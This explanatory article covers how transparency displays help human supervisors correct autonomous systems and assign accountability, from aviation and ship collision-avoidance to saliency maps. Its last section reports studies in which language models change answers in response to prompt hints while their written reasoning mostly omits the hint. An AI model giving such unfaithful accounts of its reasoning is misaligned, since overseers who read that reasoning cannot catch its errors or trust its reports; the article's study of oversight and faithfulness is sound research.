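# Following an AI system's decisions in safety-critical operations: how transparency bears on error correction and accountability

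## Human supervision of autonomous systems: the basic terms

Human supervision of an autonomous system means that a person monitors a machine that proposes or makes decisions, and steps in when the machine gets one wrong. Aviation and nuclear power have long used this arrangement, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have written about its difficulties since at least the early 1980s. With AI, it has spread to hospitals, cars, ships and emergency services. It has also become harder, because a system that learned its behaviour from data is often difficult to understand, even for the people who built it. One popular remedy is to show the supervisor how the system reaches its decisions. Whether this works matters most in safety-critical operations, where a wrong or late decision can kill, injure or cause major damage.

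A supervisor is the person who oversees the system while it runs and can accept, reject or override what it does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it makes harm rarer or less severe. In their account, a supervisor needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), human oversight is a primary means of reducing risk under the European Union's AI Act, and supervisors are expected to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override them where necessary and guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the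 evidence.

### Who acts if the supervisor does nothing

Supervision comes in three basic arrangements. In the least automated, the system recommends and a person decides. In an emergency department, for example, an AI tool may highlight regions of a head scan that suggest bleeding in the brain and give a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the images and decides on treatment. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes one in which airline pilots, working as ground staff, had to find landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destination. A flight-planning system recommended diversions and the pilots checked them.

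Other systems act without needing approval, but a person may override them. In further experiments from the same review, participants watched uninhabited aircraft that flew themselves during a search task. The aircraft followed their flight path without anyone having to approve it, and participants took manual control to steer them away from hazards.

In the last arrangement, a person only monitors the system. For example, a car's automatic emergency braking acts too fast for anyone in the car to correct the decision, so the driver can at most observe the result. In six of the 17 experiments, participants also only watched, for instance from inside a self-driving vehicle.

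Engineers often describe these positions as "in the loop" and "on the loop", but the terms are vague enough that two people can use them to mean opposite things. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a better test based on what happens if the human contributes nothing. If no decision comes out, the human is a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is a switch. Older scales of automation rank systems by how much authority the machine has and don't mark this distinction. On one such scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the two levels are adjacent, the human's silence blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. In an emergency, either can do damage, because a gate holds up needed help when the human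 doesn't respond, and a switch lets a mistake through.

The test applies separately to each decision a machine makes. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency on its own. Within one journey, the same driver must approve some decisions, can veto others, and has no say in others at the moment they are made. The driver may still have some influence over emergency braking beforehand, if the driver can set how sensitive it should be.

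A strong position does not guarantee strong supervision either, since a mandatory signature counts as a gate however little thought goes into it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, watching for exceptions depends on vigilance that declines over time, and review of aggregate results finds harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also argues that approving each action is impossible by construction for an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task. This is fair for approval of every action, but a designer can still reserve the few most consequential actions for a human decision, and the paper recommends approval above a certain level of stakes.

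### Seeing through a system and seeing into it

In human-factors research, "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the first, people see *through* a system and stop noticing it. For example, someone steering a robot from a distance, with no lag and a good view through its cameras, attends to the robot's surroundings and forgets the equipment in between. In the second, people notice the system and can see *into* it, because it shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Van de Merwe and colleagues remark that "apparent" would be a better word for this second sense, which is the only one that bears on whether a supervisor can catch the system's mistakes. Researchers commonly grade displays of this kind into levels, according to how much of the system's reasoning and forecast they include.

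Visible information may still be false. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE. Its definition of transparency requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form the recipient can understand. Honesty is the hardest requirement to meet, because an explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong about what produced the output. An explanation here is a statement or display offered as the reason for one particular output, and it is faithful if it reflects what produced that output.

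Following one decision also differs from understanding the model as a whole. Suppose a dispatch system sends an ambulance from a distant station instead of a nearby one. To follow that decision, the dispatcher needs to see that the system has the nearer crew's road listed as closed. If she knows the road reopened an hour ago, she can correct the mistake at once, without knowing how the software works in general. Understanding the model means knowing what it usually takes into account and where it tends to fail, for example that its map of closures is updated late. The dispatcher can use that knowledge to decide which decisions to check, but she cannot tell from it whether the one on her screen is wrong.

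People also gain the two kinds of understanding at different times. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, distinguishes display transparency, which helps people understand what the system is doing in real time, from explainability, which helps them understand the logic behind an action afterwards. The committee thinks that in fast operations people base their decisions on the live display, while explanations mostly improve their general understanding of the system for next time. When there is time to read an explanation before deciding, it may affect the decision directly. The committee adds that this general understanding is hard to keep up to date when a system continues to learn, so it expects a greater need for both live displays and explanations. Some researchers want more information on the live display, while others think that people under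 time pressure are too overloaded to evaluate the system as it runs, and should get the information in training beforehand or in a review afterwards.

### Two ways to rely wrongly

A supervisor can err by accepting bad advice from an autonomous system or by rejecting good advice. Human-factors researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
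|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Correct acceptance | Error: good advice lost |
| Recommendation is wrong | Error: mistake goes through | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the supervisor accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the supervisor rejects. Both are needed to assess a supervisor, because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to supervise. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a supervisor who accepts every recommendation has a hit rate of 100%, a correct rejection rate of zero, and 95 correct decisions. A supervisor with a hit rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 60% accepts, on average, 85.5 of the correct recommendations and rejects 3 of the 5 wrong ones. That makes 88.5 correct decisions, so this supervisor has lower overall accuracy than the one who never checks.

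Which supervisor does better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a wrongly rejected recommendation does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly accepted one does *k* units, the first supervisor's errors do 5*k* units of harm and the colleague's do 9.5 + 2*k*. The colleague does better when *k* exceeds about 3.2. Missing a brain haemorrhage is easily that many times worse than an unnecessary second reading. But rejection is not always the cautious choice. A dispatcher who overrides a correct recommendation may send an ambulance that takes longer to arrive.

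### The automation conundrum

When a system is nearly always right, checking it is nearly always wasted effort, so a supervisor who accepts all its decisions is not necessarily lazy. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley named this problem the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less aware its supervisor will be of what is happening and the less able to take over when needed. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) gives Endsley's reasons. People grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much, and get bored watching it, and these problems get worse as the automation improves.

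The frequency of errors alone explains much of this. A supervisor who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that errs once in 20 sees two or three mistakes a day and stays in practice. If the system errs once in 10,000, a mistake comes about once every 200 working days. The National Academies committee also reports that manual skills fade just when a takeover would demand more than ordinary skill, and that automation frees people for other tasks, which then take their attention. It adds that more automation tends to improve results when all is well and worsen them when it fails, which researchers call the lumberjack effect. The committee also raises complacency when it discusses automation that takes control only at certain moments, such as a system in US Air Force fighters that takes the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. That system has saved several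 lives, but it may also make pilots more complacent.

A more reliable system can still be safer despite the conundrum, because it fails less often. The conundrum concerns what happens once a failure has occurred. If a system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the share of errors that its supervisor catches falls from 80% to 20%, uncaught errors still drop from 1 in 100 decisions to 1 in 250. But the organisation then depends almost entirely on the machine, with little human backup against a fault that the designers did not foresee.

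Transparency appeals to researchers partly because it might keep supervisors aware of a system's workings without giving up any of the automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility of such a "free lunch". The National Academies committee is more guarded, pointing out that more transparency helps only if the supervisor is already paying attention to the system, and that reliable automation draws this attention away.

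### Accountability

When a mistake gets through, somebody may have to answer for it. The kind of accountability that matters after an accident is a mechanism, an institutional relation in which one party can call another to account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a sense often used simply to praise officials who behave openly and fairly.

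Suppose a patient dies after a radiologist accepts an AI tool's all-clear. The radiologist is an actor, and the hospital may be one too, since an organisation can be an actor. The forum might be a court or a medical disciplinary tribunal. The account is the radiologist's explanation of why the all-clear seemed good enough, and the consequences could range from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because without that possibility the actor is merely providing information.

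Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but his definition has two implications for AI. First, openness alone is not accountability, because it does not guarantee that a forum will examine what is disclosed. A hospital that publishes full documentation of its software has not been held to account until someone with standing asks about it and can act on the reply. Second, software is not an actor in his sense. Its displayed reasoning can serve as evidence when a person or organisation gives an account, but it cannot replace that account, because a program has no obligations to a tribunal and no licence that can be revoked. It is often unclear who should answer, because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. At worst there is a responsibility gap, where no person had the knowledge and control needed to be fairly blamed for a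 harm.

Accountability also involves reconstructing past events, which requires different information from live correction. Before treatment starts, the radiologist on shift has to know which region looks suspicious and how certain the tool is, and extensive explanations are of little use to her while she is working. An investigator months later has time for detail and wants much more of it: the events that led up to the error, the system's internal decision process, what the radiologist saw, and what she did and when. Winfield and colleagues distinguish five audiences with different needs (end users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses) and consider a recorder like an aircraft's black box essential for autonomous systems. An uncluttered screen that leaves no record may serve the radiologist well but give the investigator nothing to examine,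 and a complete log is too detailed for the radiologist to use during a shift.

### Six conditions

Following a system's decisions can therefore help with correction, with accountability, with both or with neither. It depends on six conditions:

1. The supervisor is able to see relevant information about the decision.
2. That information is faithful to what produced the decision.
3. The supervisor notices the mistake.
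4. There is time, and a working means, to correct it.
5. A record remains from which others can reconstruct what happened.
6. Someone answers for the outcome before a forum that can judge it.

They are a more detailed version of the demand for meaningful human control, which arose in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility.

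The display leads to a correction only if the first four conditions all hold. If each held in nine cases out of ten, given that the ones before it held, this would happen in about two thirds of cases (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A supervisor can also catch a mistake without the display's help, as when a radiologist sees the bleed on the scan herself. If the third condition fails, accountability is still possible, since a forum can examine a mistake that nobody noticed at the time, provided that the record exists. It is a bigger problem if the fourth fails while the sixth holds, because the supervisor then answers for something she had no power to stop. Gaube and colleagues count this among the most serious faults of badly designed oversight, which makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, yet looks like control from outside.

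## What a supervisor can be shown about a decision

Designers often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to decide what to show on a supervisor's screen. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots and uninhabited vehicles, and presented it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014).

### The three levels of the SAT model

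Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action and the constraints that shaped it, such as fuel, terrain or a no-fly zone. Level 3 covers what the system predicts will happen, including the likely consequences and the chance of success. Chen and colleagues also put the uncertainty of a prediction in level 3, though later experimenters have often displayed it separately. On one robot's display, for example, a hazard whose position was uncertain had a wider, fainter halo around its icon.

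The SAT levels mirror Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person grasps a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. Chen and colleagues turned these steps into requirements for a display. They also borrowed from a framework that describes software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and from research on trust, which had found that people need to know an automated system's purpose, process and performance. The SAT levels don't have to build on one another as Endsley's steps do. A supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between.

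Some of the displays in the Army report are very simple. A dashed line on a map marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the supervisor confirms it (level 1). The size of each vehicle's icon can show how soon it would arrive, and the icon's opacity can show how well its equipment suits the task, which helps explain why the system did not send the nearest vehicle (level 2). A large but faded icon means that the vehicle is close but has the wrong equipment. Other items are harder to assign to a single level. A fuel gauge that warns when a plan would use up the reserve appears under level 2, although it is also a forecast, and the system's record of past performance appears under both level 2 and level 3.

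If the display reveals that a system is unreliable, people ought to trust it less. Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect transparency to increase trust.

Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display well, because people misread probabilities, especially extreme ones. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest ranges instead of single numbers, graphics instead of numerals, and special training, though they acknowledge that the research on this is far from clear. In one air traffic control study they describe, a graphic display of the likely error in speed and heading worked better than a single probability, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. They also advise military designers to express outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when a choice is framed in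 terms of losses. This advice is more debatable, because "90% likely to succeed" and "10% likely to fail" carry the same information, and a designer who picks one of them influences the decision as well as informing it.

### Letting the supervisor answer back

In the original model, information flows only from the system to the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to two-way communication, under the name Dynamic SAT. Suppose a system proposes a plan that satisfies three constraints, and the supervisor knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the display shows the constraints, she can tell the system to drop that one and plan again. Otherwise, she might never realise that a better plan exists.

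The extension also covers who is responsible for which task, and the system's estimate of what the person is doing. An early version was the display for a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. It included the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing, so that they could notice if it was wrong. They could not yet correct it through the display, but the designers planned to add controls for this. Two-way communication lets a supervisor correct one faulty assumption and keep the rest of the plan. But this also adds to her work, and it only helps if the system can use what she enters.

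### Same level, different contents

Researchers have put different information into the SAT levels, which makes it hard to use the levels to compare experiments. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. All five began with a basic plan or basic information and then added the system's reasoning. To produce "high" transparency, three studies then added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty, and one added when the system had received its information. Two studies had a fourth step that combined forecasts with uncertainty.

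In one study, participants guided a convoy with the help of a software agent that recommended route changes. Some received only the recommendation, some also received a reason ("Dense Fog"), and some received the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. When participants knew little about the alternative route, those who got the reason alone performed better and deferred less to the agent. Those who also got the age of the report did about as badly as those who got no reason. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests ambiguity as a likely cause, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. The harm may therefore have come from one badly chosen item rather than from too much transparency.

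Van de Merwe and colleagues report that earlier reviews found no consistent link between the amount of transparency and performance, which is unsurprising when the contents vary this much. The form of the explanation and the kind of automation also matter. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a better effect on participants than prescriptive ones. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control, in which transparency helped people when the automation worked at the level of single components. The benefit did not reappear when the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays.

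### An example: a ship changes course

Suppose an autonomous ship meets another vessel head-on in open water, and its software decides to turn 12 degrees to starboard while a supervisor on shore follows on a radar screen. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for such a screen, based on an analysis of what navigators need to know. The design adds information in layers, starting with the decision, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid the collision.

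The simplest display corresponds roughly to SAT level 1. It shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, the letters "GW" for "give way", and the current and next course and speed. The next layer adds the analysis, which is close to level 2. It colours the vessel on a collision course red and another that matters during the turn orange. Tags give the type of encounter ("HO" for head-on) and the type of vessel, and an indicator around the ship marks where it has room to manoeuvre. The fullest display adds the inputs by circling every detected object in green and showing the state of the sensors. SAT has no separate level for these inputs. The design also lacks a layer for forecasts. A full level 3 display would add the other vessels' predicted paths and how close they are predicted to come, with a margin of error.

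Suppose the system has missed a small fishing boat. At level 1 the supervisor sees a track that crosses seemingly clear water. At level 2 the boat has no colour, but neither do vessels that the system detected and classed as harmless, so the supervisor can't tell from the missing colour whether the system detected the boat. A forecast also leaves the boat out. Only the inputs reveal the error, because the boat's radar echo lacks the green circle that marks echoes the system has registered. If the radar picked up no echo, every layer looks normal, and the supervisor needs a camera or another sensor to find the boat.

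A misapplied rule shows up at level 2. If another ship is crossing from the port side, the international collision regulations require it to give way while the autonomous ship keeps its course and speed. Suppose the software instead classes the encounter as head-on and turns. At level 1, an experienced navigator may find the turn odd, but she can't tell what caused it. At level 2, she sees the tag "HO" (head-on) next to a ship that is plainly crossing. A level 3 forecast could even reassure her, because it may show the two ships passing well clear of each other. The danger arises when the other ship follows the rules and manoeuvres too.

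Levels 1 and 2 can look faultless even when the forecast is wrong. For example, the software may expect an approaching ferry to continue straight on when the ferry is about to turn into a harbour. Level 3 draws the ferry's expected path past the harbour entrance, but that path will look plausible until the ferry turns unless the supervisor knows the timetable. To recognise a fault on the display, a supervisor needs something to compare it with, such as an echo, the angle between two ships or a ferry timetable.

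The same team then tested layers of this kind with 34 navigators (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The navigators interpreted what a collision and grounding avoidance system displayed in 16 traffic situations of two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. The task was harder in complex traffic, but with more transparency the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well there as in simple traffic. But they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display also included its reasoning, and the researchers warn designers to be careful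 about using such displays where time is critical.

These results concern understanding, because the navigators only had to interpret the display, not take over the ship. The traffic situations that the team developed in preparation were also fairly simple, with only one other vessel in conflict with the ship at a time. The team left out bad weather and technical failures, when a supervisor would most need to see the state of the sensors.

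### Where the displayed reasons come from

SAT specifies what to display but not how to obtain it, which is a difficulty for level 2. A conventional collision-avoidance program can list the rule it applied. A neural network has no explicit rules to list, so its designers need another way to produce reasons.

A system can decide by applying rules, or a model small enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The display then shows the rule that applied, such as "vessel ahead on opposite course, therefore head-on, therefore turn to starboard". Because the system decides by applying these rules, the displayed rule is the actual reason, at least for the part that the rules decide. On a modern ship, though, a neural network may have classified the object as a vessel, and the rule does not show how it did so.

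Another option is to leave the model unchanged and run a separate procedure on it after it produces an output. The result may be a heat map over a camera image, a ranking of the factors that mattered most, or a statement of what would have changed the decision. This works with models that nobody can read directly. But a heat map only shows the supervisor where to look, and she has to guess how the model interpreted that area. The explanation also may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

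A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely its decision is to be correct. If the score is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the decisions marked 90% will be correct. This helps a supervisor choose which decisions to check, but the score gives no reasons for a decision, so it doesn't show her what to look for. The score may also be high when the decision is wrong, as when a system misses a fishing boat and concludes that the water ahead is clear.

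Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before answering. This format is the easiest for a newcomer to follow, and it can cover the goal, the reasons and the forecast at once. But it is by far the longest, and it may not be faithful either.

The reading times below are rough estimates for a single decision, at an ordinary silent reading speed of about 240 words a minute.

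| Source of the display | What the supervisor reads | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule or model | One rule of about 20 words | 5 seconds |
| Explanation generated afterwards | A heat map or a short ranking | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Confidence score | A number or a bar | 1 second |
| Language model's written reasoning | About 600 words | 2.5 minutes |

A supervisor with 30 seconds to decide could read about 120 words, a fifth of the language model's text, and would have no time left to think about them. She could read a summary instead, but then she depends on both the text and the summary being accurate.

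A good display takes time to read, but it also saves work. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that in most studies extra transparency shortened decision times or left them unchanged. The effect seems to depend a lot on the layout and the task. In one study of vehicle planning, participants took no longer with the fullest display, which used text, map icons and a pie chart. They took significantly longer in a near-repeat of the study, which moved the information to a separate area below the map and displayed uncertainty separately. A graph that does a calculation for the supervisor can save at least as much time as it takes to read. The navigators had no such calculation for a display to do, which may be why the reasoning slowed them down.

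### Who chooses what appears

The simplest arrangement is a fixed display, with the same items in the same places for every decision. Supervisors can learn to scan it quickly, and they notice when something is missing. But it gives a routine decision as much space as a doubtful one.

A display could instead adapt to the supervisor. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose this for autonomous ships after reviewing 100 studies. Their framework would estimate the supervisor's state while she works and adjust what the system explains, and when, so that she is less overloaded and can take over sooner. *Efficiently Explained*, a paper on passengers in autonomous vehicles, points out that an explanation takes mental effort to process but leaving one out can also add to the workload,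 so the adjustment is difficult to get right. An adaptive display would also remove detail when the supervisor is busiest, which may be when the system is performing poorly, and an empty panel could mean either that there is nothing to report or that the software has hidden something. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping the action and the forecast always visible and adapting only the reasoning.

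The remaining option is to let supervisors open the detail when they want it, in the hope that they will read it more carefully if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with students. In each mission, participants had up to half a minute to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The detailed display added graphs of how it had calculated each score. When the aid overlooked something, such as rain on the route, the symbol for it was missing from the graph, so participants could detect the error.

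In the first experiment, 73 participants each completed 150 missions: 50 with the basic display, 50 with the detailed one, and 50 in which they could choose. They asked for the detailed display in 39% of the missions where they had a choice. Twelve people never asked for it and four always did. Participants chose it for missions they considered harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus, but they did not ask for the detailed display significantly more often in those missions (40%) than in low-risk ones (37%).

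Participants were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when they always had the detailed one. The hit rate was 91% with the choice, 92% with the fixed detailed display and 88% with the basic one. The correct rejection rate and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants also reported a higher workload in the block where they had to choose.

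Because the detailed display had brought no gain in sensitivity, Tatasciore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 new participants and a simpler procedure, in which participants could open the detail at any point with one click. The results were similar. Participants opened the detail in 43% of missions, 21 never opened it, and accuracy was no better than with the fixed detailed display. Results were more encouraging in an earlier vehicle study that the researchers cite, where participants asked for more information on 68% of trials and decided faster, at similar accuracy, than people who had to step through everything in a fixed order.

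The participants were students with a few hours' practice, and professionals may choose better, but the pattern in the first experiment is still a warning for designers. Participants there had to choose before they saw the aid's advice, so they could base their choice only on how hard the mission looked. They could therefore accept a wrong recommendation on an easy-looking mission without opening the graphs. In the second experiment they could see the advice first, but they opened the detail hardly more often. If supervisors in the field behave the same way, designers who want them to see the reasoning in high-stakes cases will have to display it by default.

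## Whether the displayed reasoning is what produced the decision

An explanation that doesn't reflect how an AI system reached its decision hinders both error correction and accountability, however clear it is. Suppose an AI tool clears a head scan and gives "no dense areas in the brain tissue" as its reason, when the output really depended on a label identifying the scanner. The radiologist looks for dense areas, sees nothing obvious and accepts the all-clear, so she has checked a reason the tool didn't use. If the patient later dies of a bleed, the hospital will wrongly tell the inquiry that the tool assessed the brain tissue, and the fault will go uncorrected.

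### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. A model that learns from explanations written by people can produce very plausible text, but nothing ensures that the text is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it has legal consequences.

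The difference matters most when the system is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision will often look bad. If the tool had given the scanner label as its reason, the radiologist would have seen at once that the all-clear was worthless. A designer who keeps only the explanations that users find convincing may remove the ones that would alert them to errors. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

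People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though they have nothing to do with how the system decides. The highlights would warn users of errors but would badly mislead anyone investigating how the system reached a decision.

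Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

### Models that people can read

Designers can avoid this problem by using a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do so whenever the stakes are high. A separate explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

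Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may not show how the model reached them, because it can use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica confused its own approximation of COMPAS with the real model when it concluded that the score depended on race.

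COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin sets it against a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were about equally accurate. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

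Here λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin disputes critics' claim that readable models lose accuracy, calling it a myth where the data come as a table with meaningful columns. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data. But she accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, and that readable models take more expertise and computing to build. Her case is therefore strong for a triage form with 20 fields and weaker for a scan or a recording of an emergency call, although she believes designers can make even vision models partly readable without losing accuracy.

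A readable model that is less accurate may still be safer if supervisors catch more of its errors. If it errs in 6% of cases and supervisors catch half of the errors, errors go uncaught in 3% of cases. If an unreadable model errs in 4% of cases and supervisors catch a fifth of the errors, errors go uncaught in 3.2%. The comparison depends on whether readability helps supervisors that much, which an organisation would have to measure.

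A readable model can also hide bad inputs, because a rule shows how the model used a value but not whether the value was right. Rudin gives typing errors as a reason to prefer short models. If each field has a 1% chance of an error, about 73% of forms with 130 fields contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three fields. But a short model that receives the wrong age can still give a wrong decision with a faithful explanation. The display should show the value next to the rule, so that a dispatcher who sees "age 25" can notice the error if the caller described a pensioner.

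The problem is harder to spot when a neural network supplies the input, as on the autonomous ship. Rudin describes a network for X-rays that responded to the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not anything about the patient's body. She argues that a readable model would have exposed this. But if a readable rule took that network's score as an input, the rule would look sound even though the score depended on the word "portable". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test. Researchers had made this claim for attention mechanisms, which weight some of a neural network's inputs more than others, until later work cast doubt on it.

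### Heat maps and randomisation tests

For models that nobody can read, designers often use feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on the output. The basic version computes a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. In an invented risk score, S = 2 × (chest pain) + 0.1 × (age), where chest pain counts as 1 if present, the gradient is 2 for chest pain and 0.1 for age, so chest pain seems to matter more. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the value of the input. For a 60-year-old patient with chest pain, this gives 2 for chest pain and 6 for age, so age seems to matter more. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of a small change in an input and the second measures the input's contribution to the total. A label such as "most important factor" is therefore ambiguous unless the supervisor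 knows which method produced it.

For an image, the software calculates such a score for every pixel and displays the scores as a heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, which destroyed what the network had learned. A heat map that reflects that learning should change a lot. They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. This network could only guess on new images, so its heat maps should also have looked different from those of a properly trained one.

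Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Two others, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed, and their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Other methods gave mixed results. For a photograph of a bird, their maps still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A heat map that traces an organ could therefore convince a radiologist without containing any information about the diagnosis.

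These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on specially built tasks with several objects in each picture, and guided backpropagation passed on those tasks. Researchers still use the original procedure, for example to check a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But it is a weak test, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the model. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a dog, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

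### Written reasoning and hinted answers

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt could influence a language model's answers without being mentioned in its explanations. Later researchers developed this into a standard test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The model's score is the share of such switches in which its written reasoning mentions the hint.

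*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a supervisor should not assume that longer reasoning is more faithful. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

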